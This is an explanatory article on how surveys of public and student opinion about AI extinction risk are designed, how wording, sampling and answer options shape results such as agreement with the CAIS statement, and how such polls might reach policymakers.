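# How Surveys of Public and Student Opinion on AI Risk Reach Elites and Policymakers

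## What these surveys are and how they are supposed to affect policy

Pollsters have surveyed the public, students and other groups about the dangers of artificial intelligence since the mid-2010s, usually so that researchers, journalists and officials can learn how worried people are and what they want done. The number of these surveys rose steeply in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had brought the technology to a mass audience. Many of them touch on existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

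A survey puts a fixed set of questions to a sample, the people who answer, from whom researchers infer what a larger population thinks. Surveys on AI risk often ask how far people agree that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Jamie Elsey and David Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put this question to about 2,400 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023. They estimated from the answers that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

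Taken literally, agreeing with the statement means thinking the danger is real and large enough to deserve the kind of effort that governments put into pandemics and nuclear weapons. The answer doesn't show how likely the person thinks extinction is, which law they would want, or what they would give up for it. Two people who tick "somewhat agree" are counted the same, even if one has followed the subject for years and would change her vote over it, while the other had never considered it before the survey and finds it hard to be against preventing extinction. Elsey and Moss warned when reporting their results that people who accept the statement may not accept specific policies, and that people who reject the comparison with nuclear war may still back concrete measures against AI risk.

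A "disagree" answer is no easier to interpret. In 23.4% of the explanations in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them allowed that it might pose other risks. Others thought different threats were more urgent, and still others thought AI was harmless for now but might not be later. Someone in that last group could easily support the same law as someone who agreed with the statement.

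### Where the question came from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released the sentence on 30 May 2023 as an open statement, not a survey question, and people now call it the CAIS statement. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as making severe risks easier to discuss and creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take them seriously. US congressman Ted Lieu is among the signatories.

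Kevin Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at the statement's launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose the text was only 22 words because it had to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and the remedies, and a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. Vague wording is a sensible way to gather signatures, but it becomes a problem when the statement is used as a survey item, because respondents with different views can also agree with it.

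The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI "threatens humanity's future". The figure matches a Reuters/Ipsos survey from two weeks earlier. According to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, 61% in that survey thought the uncontrollable effects of AI *could* be so harmful as to risk humankind's future. If it is the same poll, the press release left out the "could" and made the finding sound stronger.

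Within a week of the launch, Rethink Priorities and the polling firm YouGov had both turned the statement into a survey question. The consultancy Public First also put it to people in Britain, and its *AI Safety* reports that 48% agreed and 12% disagreed. The UK government used it in a survey of several countries. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares three more results: 70% agreement among US voters in July 2023, about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 96% among people who had just attended a Harvard talk on AI and extinction. The statement was identical each time, so most of the variation must come from who answered, when, and in what setting.

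### From the 2018 survey to the polls of 2023

Before ChatGPT, pollsters asked about the subject only occasionally. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe led the broadest early effort at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018, and they published the results in 2019. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

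The Center for the Governance of AI asked about danger very differently from the CAIS item. Its *Topline questionnaire* lists fifteen global risks, including climate change, water crises, terrorism and "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence". Each respondent saw five of these, chosen at random and shown one at a time, and rated how likely each was within ten years and how much damage it would do. About 28% gave harmful consequences of AI a more than 60% chance, compared with 62% who said the same of large cyber attacks. 35% expected the damage from AI to be severe or catastrophic, the lowest share for any of the fifteen risks, compared with 69% for weapons of mass destruction and a little over half for the spread of infectious disease.

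Those last two are close to the risks that the CAIS statement places beside AI. When Americans rated each risk separately in 2018, they rated AI well below both. The comparison is loose, since the 2018 item covered widespread harm of any kind and the two questions were asked five eventful years apart. Still, people can agree that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war without giving all three similar ratings when they consider each alone.

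Respondents to the 2018 survey expressed more concern in other answers. About 82% wanted AI or robots carefully managed. Asked to imagine machines that outdo the median human at almost every economically relevant task, 12% expected the outcome to be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the list for AI Impacts, noticed the mismatch and suggested that some people predict enormous consequences when a question prompts them to think about AI in those terms, but answer the other questions as if they expected no such consequences.

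Zhang and Dafoe also gave a reason for collecting such data. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), their paper on the survey, they observed that public opinion had so far done little to shape the discussion of AI, though it had shaped American policy on immigration, trade, international conflicts and climate change. In the fuller report, they expected, by analogy with those issues, that the public's influence on AI policy would grow. They called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

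Of the 45 surveys that AI Impacts had counted by January 2024, roughly ten date from 2022 or earlier and nearly all the rest from 2023. Pollsters often took their questions from the news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models, and by early April YouGov had asked more than 20,000 Americans about the pause. In July, Ipsos asked people whether they trusted AI companies to keep their voluntary commitments to the White House. Much of the public opinion on AI policy that surveys recorded in 2023 is therefore a reaction to proposals that others had just made.

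### Who runs the surveys, and what for

Most of these surveys are academic work. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of AI opinion research in which 174 of 189 public surveys came from academic publications. The main purpose of academic surveys is to measure what people believe and which beliefs go together, whether or not anyone has asked for the results.

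Officials are probably more likely to see the polls that news organisations run with commercial firms, such as those from Fox News, Reuters with Ipsos, or Axios with Morning Consult. These polls also measure opinion, but their questions tend to follow that week's headlines, and few repeat a question often enough to show a trend.

Governments have done more of the tracking, which means asking new samples the same question at regular intervals. Britain has had several such series, and its Office for National Statistics was asking about AI every fortnight when Dreksler and colleagues wrote. Germany had a monthly survey of a thousand people from 2020 to 2024. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker in the United States as of January 2025, which is a problem because people often claim that American concern is rising.

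Campaign groups poll to persuade. The AI Policy Institute's September 2023 press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, describes the institute's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. A commissioned poll is one paid for by an organisation with a stake in the result. Its numbers can be accurate, but AI Impacts raises the concern that two other sponsors, the progressive polling group Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. The published figures could then lean one way as a group even if each is honestly reported.

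Companies and consultancies such as Deloitte also run surveys, and some research in this field is paywalled or kept within the firm that did it. Students are the smallest group of sponsors. The Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed 273 undergraduates in 2024 and could use the answers to advise its own university, a much closer audience than a national legislature.

These purposes overlap. A campaign group may track opinion for years with good questions because it hopes to use the trend to persuade people, and an academic who set out only to measure opinion may end up advising a ministry.

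### The argument in five premises

Most sponsors would like their results to reach elites, people with unusual influence on public decisions or debate, such as legislators, senior officials and their staff, executives, editors and leading academics. Sponsors differ on how that would help. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) emphasize informing policymakers. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, they argue that neglecting the public may be a strategic error as well as a democratic one, because rules that ignore what people think can lose legitimacy and stop working. Rethink Priorities, introducing a poll in Britain, made the narrower point that public perceptions may affect which AI policies are viable. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) emphasizes public pressure. It argues that at least some groups of the public have to demand action, and that talking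 about extinction is a poor way to get them to do so.

Whichever of these one has in mind, the full case for expecting a survey to improve policy needs something like the following five premises.

1. The survey records opinions that people really hold. This is false if many respondents had no opinion until the question appeared and made one up on the spot (political scientists call the result a nonattitude), if they tend to agree with any statement put to them, or if the sample differs from the population in ways that the pollster has not corrected.

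2. People give the issue weight. The usual word is salience: how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from how worried the person claims to be when a pollster brings it up. The premise fails if people who sincerely agree with the CAIS statement never vote, donate or write to a representative because of it. Surveys rarely check. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, and only 7% concerned behaviour.

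3. Officials see the result and believe it. It may never reach them. Or it may reach them and change nothing, because they distrust whoever paid for it or already have a settled picture of what their voters think.

4. Officials have reason to respond. A legislator who expects to lose votes or standing by ignoring the issue has one, and so does a legislator who simply thinks that public wishes ought to count. The premise is false where neither motive operates, or where party leaders, donors or industry pull harder in the other direction.

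5. Attention leads to action. Policy attention is the time and effort that officials give to an issue, which is separate from the decision they reach on it. A committee can hold hearings for a year and pass nothing. The premise also fails in a less visible way if officials do act but would have done the same without the survey, for instance because they had already made up their minds and the public was following them.

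An argument that depends on several premises is less likely to hold than each premise suggests on its own. If each of five premises held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases. Real premises are not independent (officials have more reason to respond to an issue that weighs heavily with voters), so this figure is only a rough guide to how several plausible premises can produce a doubtful conclusion.

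Someone who only wants a law passed does not need all of these premises to be true. Suppose a legislator reads that 70% of voters agree with the CAIS statement, takes this as pressure from voters, and acts. Most of the 70% might never have thought about the matter before the survey. Premises 1 and 2 would then both be false, but the legislator would still have acted because of the poll. A campaigner might be content with that, but anyone who values surveys because they let the public's own views guide policy has no reason to be.

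## How question wording and sampling change the answers

People have opinions whether or not a pollster asks about them, but pollsters see only the boxes people tick in response to one particular wording and set of answer options, with perhaps four minutes to finish the whole questionnaire. To infer what a population thinks, pollsters have to assume that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, and that another reasonable wording would have produced much the same result. Polls on AI risk give plenty of reason to doubt both assumptions, and comparing the polls often gives a rough idea of how large the errors are.

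### Who ends up in the sample

In a random sample every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a computer dials telephone numbers at random. Pollsters can then calculate sampling error, the difference between sample and population that comes from luck alone. If a share p of the sample (written as a fraction) gives some answer, and n people took part, the margin of error is

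1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the sample's share and the population's. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error. The range from the sample's share minus this margin to the sample's share plus it would contain the population's share in about 95 out of 100 such samples. Because n is under the square root, halving the margin requires four times as many people.

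Most polls on AI risk draw on opt-in panels, pools of people who have volunteered to take online surveys, usually for a small payment. Few use random samples. For its June 2023 survey on the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities recruited through the panel company Prolific and paid each respondent £0.60 for about four minutes. Nobody knows the chance that a given American is on Prolific, so the margin-of-error formula doesn't strictly apply. Many pollsters publish a margin of error for panel samples anyway, assuming that a corrected sample behaves like a random one.

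Pollsters correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If people under 30 make up a tenth of the sample but a fifth of all adults, the pollster gives their answers double weight and everyone else's slightly less than full weight. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. Its analysts modeled how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicted the answers of each type of person, and averaged the predictions in proportion to the number of Americans of each type. This can remove the bias from having too many graduates, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who join survey panels and people of the same age, education and party who don't. The analysts checked one such difference by weighting on how often people used the internet, and their estimates hardly changed. But an online poll can't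 reach the roughly 7% of US adults who never go online.

Weighting also reduces precision, because a sample in which some answers count for much more than others behaves like a smaller one. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which 1,053 people answered over web panels, has a published margin of error of ±4.9 points. A random sample of that size would have a margin of at most ±3.0 points, and a margin of ±4.9 points corresponds to a random sample of 400 people. The survey's larger margin is probably due to heavy weighting.

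Some people click through a survey without reading it, so pollsters include questions that have only one acceptable answer. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, used the statement "While using generative AI, I have been abducted by an alien", followed by an instruction to choose the second option. They excluded everyone who chose something else, which reduced the sample from 326 responses to 273, a loss of about one in six. Rethink Priorities lost only about 4% of its June 2023 sample to failed checks, missing consent and unfinished questionnaires combined, although Prolific had already done some screening.

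### One sentence, 70% and 40%

The 70% of US voters who agreed with the CAIS statement come from a poll of 1,001 people that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, and the 40% of Harvard undergraduates from the 273 students surveyed in April 2024. If both samples were random, the margins would be:

- Voters: 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1001) ≈ 0.028, or ±2.8 points
- Students: 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 273) ≈ 0.058, or ±5.8 points

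The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* gives a margin of error of ±3.3 points for the whole survey. The margin on the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is a little over 6 points. Chance therefore can't explain the 30-point gap. There are at least four other possible explanations, and this calculation can't distinguish between them.

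The populations differ, most obviously in age. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, people aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group, but a majority of them still agreed, so youth alone wouldn't bring agreement down to 40%. Harvard students are also unusual among young people in their education and probably in how much they use AI, and either could affect their answers.

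The survey dates probably don't explain the difference. Kestin and Soares, who compare the two figures with their own, think agreement may have risen as the technology advanced. If so, the nine months between the surveys should have raised the Harvard figure.

Self-selection also seems to have narrowed the gap. Harvard students knew the survey was about AI when they chose whether to take it. Computer science students were overrepresented, and students who had taken a class on AI agreed with the statement more often than the rest. A sample that matched the student body would therefore probably have shown slightly less agreement and a wider gap. Rethink Priorities avoided some of this problem by inviting people to "A survey about current attitudes", without naming the topic. The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at a Harvard talk is the extreme case. Of the 89 attendees who completed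 both questionnaires, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk, and agreement rose only three points afterward.

The questionnaire itself may also have affected the answers. The Harvard students had five options, with "Neutral" in the middle. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 11% disagreed and 19% took neither side. Another YouGov poll, which AI Impacts lists under 5 June 2023, better indicates how much such details can matter. Among 2,000 Americans, 55% agreed with the same statement and 18% disagreed. The two YouGov polls were seven weeks apart, and agreement differed by 15 points, again far more than chance allows. One sample was of voters, and the questions around the statement were different. If changes that small can come with a 15-point difference, a good part of the 30-point gap between voters and Harvard students may have little to do with the students' views. The students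 were probably less inclined to agree than the average voter, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### Respondents who may not be people

Attention checks assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that survey researchers can no longer assume this. His abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), describes an autonomous "synthetic respondent" that he built and tested, and calls large language models a potentially existential threat to online surveys. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, nobody could tell the synthetic respondent's answers from a person's, and it got past the usual detection methods.

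Westwood's experiment shows that someone could fill a panel with machine answers, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others overstate the case and treat separate risks as one. The journal rejected their reply in May 2026. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have some stake in the reputation of online panels.

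The best evidence on how common machine-written survey responses are comes from a study that Prolific paid for, using a detection tool that Prolific built. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies as probably machine-written, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Suppose 59% of the real respondents to a poll agree with the CAIS statement. If 1% of all answers are fake, the result moves by less than a point, even when every fake answer is identical. If 16% are fake, the result could be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The choice of survey company may therefore matter more than the average rate of fake answers.

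Human fraud is older and may still be the larger problem. The researcher Leib Litman found online groups where people share tips for getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts selling worker accounts for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He concluded that much of the data that looked bot-generated came from people abroad who knew little English and wanted the fee. The 2023 polls on the CAIS statement predate Westwood's agent by two years, so bad data in them more likely came from careless or dishonest people.

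### Statements that are easy to agree with

Question wording can distort answers even when the sample is perfect. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness, haste or a feeling that the pollster must have had a reason to write it. The standard test is to reverse the statement for half the sample. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this in the 1970s, more than half of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, and more than half of the other group agreed with the reverse.

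To run the same test on the CAIS statement, a pollster would ask half the sample whether they agree that AI extinction risk should *not* be a global priority. Rethink Priorities ran a more limited test. It asked respondents both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, varied which question came first, and randomly reversed the order of the answer boxes. Support came to 58%, almost the same as agreement, so the result doesn't depend on which box people saw first. But everyone responded to the same statement, and a habit of saying yes would raise both figures.

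In an experiment in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the Center for the Governance of AI asked one group whether AI requires careful management, another whether robots do, and a third whether AI and robots do. Between 82% and 84% of each group agreed. This result is hard to interpret because perhaps Americans held the same firm view of both technologies, or perhaps almost everyone would agree that any technology requires careful management.

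More recent data suggest that people do not agree with every statement they are given. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least 21% must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a technology can have both kinds of outcome. But only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't, so many respondents did not endorse an alarming statement. Acquiescence probably inflates agreement with the CAIS statement somewhat, but it seems unlikely to account for all of it.

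### Premises inside the question

A question can also contain an assumption the respondent would not have made. The best-known dispute over this in AI concerns a survey of experts. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and half of those who answered said 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from an "existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

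When a survey asks how likely disaster is if a certain kind of machine exists, the answer is a conditional probability. Suppose a researcher thinks disaster is 10% likely if such machines exist, and that there is a 50% chance they ever will. Her probability of disaster by that route is 5%, so a headline that reports 10% doubles it. Dietterich's objection has less force against the figure that made the news. As Kestin and Soares quote it, that question asked what probability the researcher would put on "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, with no condition attached, so a sceptic could answer zero. His complaint that merely asking makes extinction look like a live possibility still applies.

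Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it never specified how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who co-led it, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. It is hard to see how a survey could find this out without using the word extinction. A stronger reason for caution is that only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers responded. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people and those keen to have a say were more likely to reply.

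Polls of the public often introduce premises in the text before a question, as polls on the proposed six-month pause did. YouGov found 69% support after a message in favour of the pause, and 58% in a follow-up with modified questions. One YouGov version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities tried to make the wording more neutral by changing the number to "some" and adding that other technology leaders disagreed. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

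Mentioning the opposition may not explain why support for the pause was several points lower. One of YouGov's own versions also mentioned the opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. The lower figure might just as well come from the different panel or from the neutral option, which 20% chose. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all of these versions, so that finding looks reliable, though the exact percentage of support doesn't.

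The way a question describes AI can have a larger effect. In January 2023, Monmouth University introduced AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in April without that phrase and estimated the share at 48%. It also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to choose between "equal" and a clear verdict. Both changes probably contributed, but nobody can tell from two separate polls how much each did.

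### Leaving people a way out

The answer options determine how a survey counts people who have no view or think that things are fine as they are. The AI Policy Institute's 1,053 respondents had to say whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83% chose slower. In the same survey, 50% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 33% disagreed, and 17% chose "not sure". Counting every unsure person as agreeing would raise the total to only 67%, so the stronger wording must also explain a good part of the drop from 83%.

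The faster-or-slower question had no option for people content with the current pace. Public First included one when it surveyed Americans in March 2023, and 39% chose it, according to the AI Impacts list. Another 33% wanted AI development to slow down and 11% wanted it to accelerate. The two surveys come from different firms and dates, so the drop from 83% to 33% in support for a slowdown isn't a clean measurement of the effect of wording. Still, a reader who saw only the 83% figure would badly overestimate how many Americans were asking for a slowdown.

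The option to be unsure also changes how lopsided opinion looks. Here are three polls from 2023 on whether a federal agency should regulate AI:

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January, by telephone | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, April, online | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, July, online | 56% | 14% | 30% |

Monmouth and the AI Policy Institute recorded almost the same support, but supporters outnumbered opponents by four to three in Monmouth's poll and by four to one in the AI Policy Institute's. The obvious difference is the 30% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents whom The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* describes as unsure. People who hear only "favor or oppose" over the telephone have to volunteer that they don't know, and many of them may instead say they oppose a new government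 agency. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities also compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration, which may have changed some answers in either direction. When a campaign group reports the ratio of support to opposition, that ratio therefore depends partly on how easily respondents could say they were unsure.

The numerical scale offered can also affect people's answers. Public First gave Americans six options for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction within a hundred years. The median answer was 1%, the third-lowest option. Rethink Priorities let people give any percentage for extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Few people already have a number in mind, and many probably take the range shown as a hint about what answer is reasonable.

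### What came before

Earlier questions can change the answer to a later one. In a classic 1948 demonstration, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. About 37% said yes. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in, the figure rose to about 73%. People who had just supported access for American reporters found it harder to refuse the same access to Communist reporters.

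Nobody has published as clean an experiment on the CAIS statement, but question order could have affected the answers to it too. In the Harvard questionnaire, the statement followed an item on whether AI would surpass humans in almost all regards within 30 years. That item could have made the danger more vivid. If so, students would have agreed with the statement even less without it. A national poll that asks about hacking, weapons and catastrophic accidents could have the same effect on a larger scale. Pollsters can deal with this by shuffling the order of questions or by asking the most important one first.

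### Lists and blank spaces

Open-ended questions let people name risks without prompting them to think of AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. A language model categorized the answers, and staff checked the categories by hand. After weighting, the researchers estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

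YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but let people pick up to three threats from a list. About 17% picked AI, a higher share than named it in the blank spaces. Climate change scored lower on YouGov's list, at 38% against 58% in the blank spaces, so a list doesn't raise every threat's score. The researchers noticed that most people in their survey filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two threats each. Most threats should therefore score lower on the list, which makes AI's higher score more striking.

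Rethink Priorities offered two possible explanations. Many people may never think of AI as an extinction risk but find it plausible when somebody else brings it up. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, until seeing it on a list makes it feel acceptable to say. An earlier US poll by Rethink Priorities offers some evidence on the second explanation. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults for their own view of the risk and for their guess at how many other Americans considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. About 9% held that view themselves, while the median guess about others was 13% and the average guess was 18%. If people reveal their own embarrassing beliefs when they describe their neighbours, this hints at some self-censorship. It could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what their neighbours think.

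The April 2023 poll also shows how much the answers depend on the number of choices. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and estimated that 4% of Americans would choose AI, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Yet 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within fifty years. The 4% excludes anyone who considers AI a serious danger but nuclear war a slightly greater one. It measures how many people put AI first, while the 22% measures how many take the possibility seriously once a pollster has raised it, so neither figure is the real level of concern.

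Tick lists can also understate belief, because people tend to tick a few examples and stop. Public First asked British respondents to select every technology they expected within thirty years, and 43% ticked a computer program as intelligent as a human. When it asked about that technology directly in another poll, 72% called it likely. The contrast between formats was larger still at Harvard. About 40% of students agreed with the CAIS statement, but when Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted 134 written answers about students' biggest concerns, only 9 were about extinction, compared with 44 about jobs.

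### Answers made up on the spot

A sceptical reading of these results is that many respondents have no opinion to measure. The political scientist Philip Converse made this case in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He drew on interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but on some questions they differed about equally. Converse, who coined the term *nonattitude*, concluded that a minority held stable opinions on those questions and that the rest answered almost as if they were flipping a coin.

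In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. The share fell to roughly a tenth or less when interviewers first asked whether people had thought about the matter. Some of those who gave opinions were presumably guessing what such an act might do and judging that, which is a sensible way to handle a strange question but doesn't measure support for the law.

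Critics of Converse replied that vague questions can make stable opinions look unstable. John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), offered a middle position in which people hold many half-formed considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On his account, a person who agrees with the CAIS statement may be drawing on a film, a headline and a general distrust of technology companies rather than inventing a view from nothing, and on another day she might draw on other things.

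Surveys about AI extinction seem likely to draw many answers from people who haven't thought about the subject before. Rethink Priorities warned in its April 2023 report that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that its questions might be picking up "pseudo-opinions". In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), only half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with some frequency, yet a majority were concerned about them. People's willingness to answer is weak evidence that they had already thought about a subject. In the 2018 survey, about 9% said they didn't know how likely harmful consequences of AI were, about the same share as for a global recession, a far more familiar danger.

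Americans agreed with the CAIS statement by 59% to 26%, so the public wasn't answering purely at random, which would have produced an even split. But people without a settled view may still have made up an answer on the spot and agreed because the statement sounds reasonable. Stable totals don't show that individuals hold settled views either, because people can change their answers in opposite directions without changing the total. Rethink Priorities found that 71% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in April 2023 and 68% in June, but it surveyed a separate sample each time. Measuring how many people hold a settled view would require putting the statement to the same people twice, some months apart.

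### Asking after the arguments

If people lack a considered opinion, pollsters can try to help them form one. The University of Maryland runs what it calls public consultation surveys, in which respondents read a briefing on a proposal, rate arguments for and against it, and only then state their position. Experts from each side review the material for accuracy and check that it includes the strongest arguments people are making.

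The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 American adults. One proposal would require AI programs that make decisions affecting people's lives, for example in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering both sets of arguments, 79% supported the test.

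These numbers are some evidence against Converse's argument. Since at least 59% found each opposing argument convincing and 79% still backed the test, then for any given opposing argument, at least 38% must have found it convincing and still supported the test. Acquiescence could have raised all the ratings, since people may call any competent argument convincing, but it less easily explains the difference between the two sides. Support was also close to the 81% that the university had recorded in 2024. Support for another proposal, a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, fell from 81% to 74%, so the method doesn't always produce the same answer.

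The design does not reduce the sampling problem. Respondents came from several opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9%. Weighting can match them to the population on age or party, but it can hardly do so on willingness to read a policy briefing. These proposals also did not include the CAIS statement, so the results are about particular rules for AI, not extinction.

The 79% figure estimates what Americans would think if they had read a balanced briefing on testing AI programs, which most voters will never do. The estimate is useful to a legislator who wants to know whether a law could survive a fair public argument. An ordinary poll, including the share who say they don't know, would tell the legislator more about what voters think today.

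## What the general public says, and how high AI ranks among its concerns

News reports on AI polls tend to conflate four things: how worried people are about AI, whether they think it threatens humanity, whether they want the government to regulate it, and how much it affects their vote. A person can hold any one of these attitudes without the others. A nurse might worry every week about what AI will do to her job without ever having thought about extinction. Someone else might find extinction plausible and support any safety law a pollster describes, but still vote on the price of petrol. The American polls of 2026 seem to include many people like this second person.

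### Worry about AI

The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans every year whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so the series avoids the main weakness of opt-in panels. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the latest round, which 3,488 adults answered between 22 and 28 June 2026:

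| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when most people first heard of ChatGPT, and the overall level has hardly changed since. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

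Pew's question can also miss a change in how strongly people feel. Someone who was already more concerned than excited gives the same answer after becoming more worried. Fox News asks voters how worried they are. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters surveyed from 12 to 15 December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. If the earlier sample was about as large, chance would rarely produce a difference of that size. Over roughly the same two years, Pew's figure fell from 52% to 50%. Both results could be right if the number of worried people stayed about the same while many of them became more worried.

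Worry about jobs has risen more clearly. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Far fewer workers worry about their own jobs, but that share is also rising. In Gallup's survey, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

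People may be right to expect fewer jobs in the country while expecting to keep their own, but the same gap appears when the question is about risk in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. About 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, 35% for the average American, and 24% for themselves. At least a quarter of the sample must have rated the risk high for society but lower for themselves. That is sensible if the danger is job losses or fake news, but makes little sense if it is human extinction, unless they expect to die before it happens. Much of the worry people report in answer to general questions is therefore probably about dangers other than extinction.

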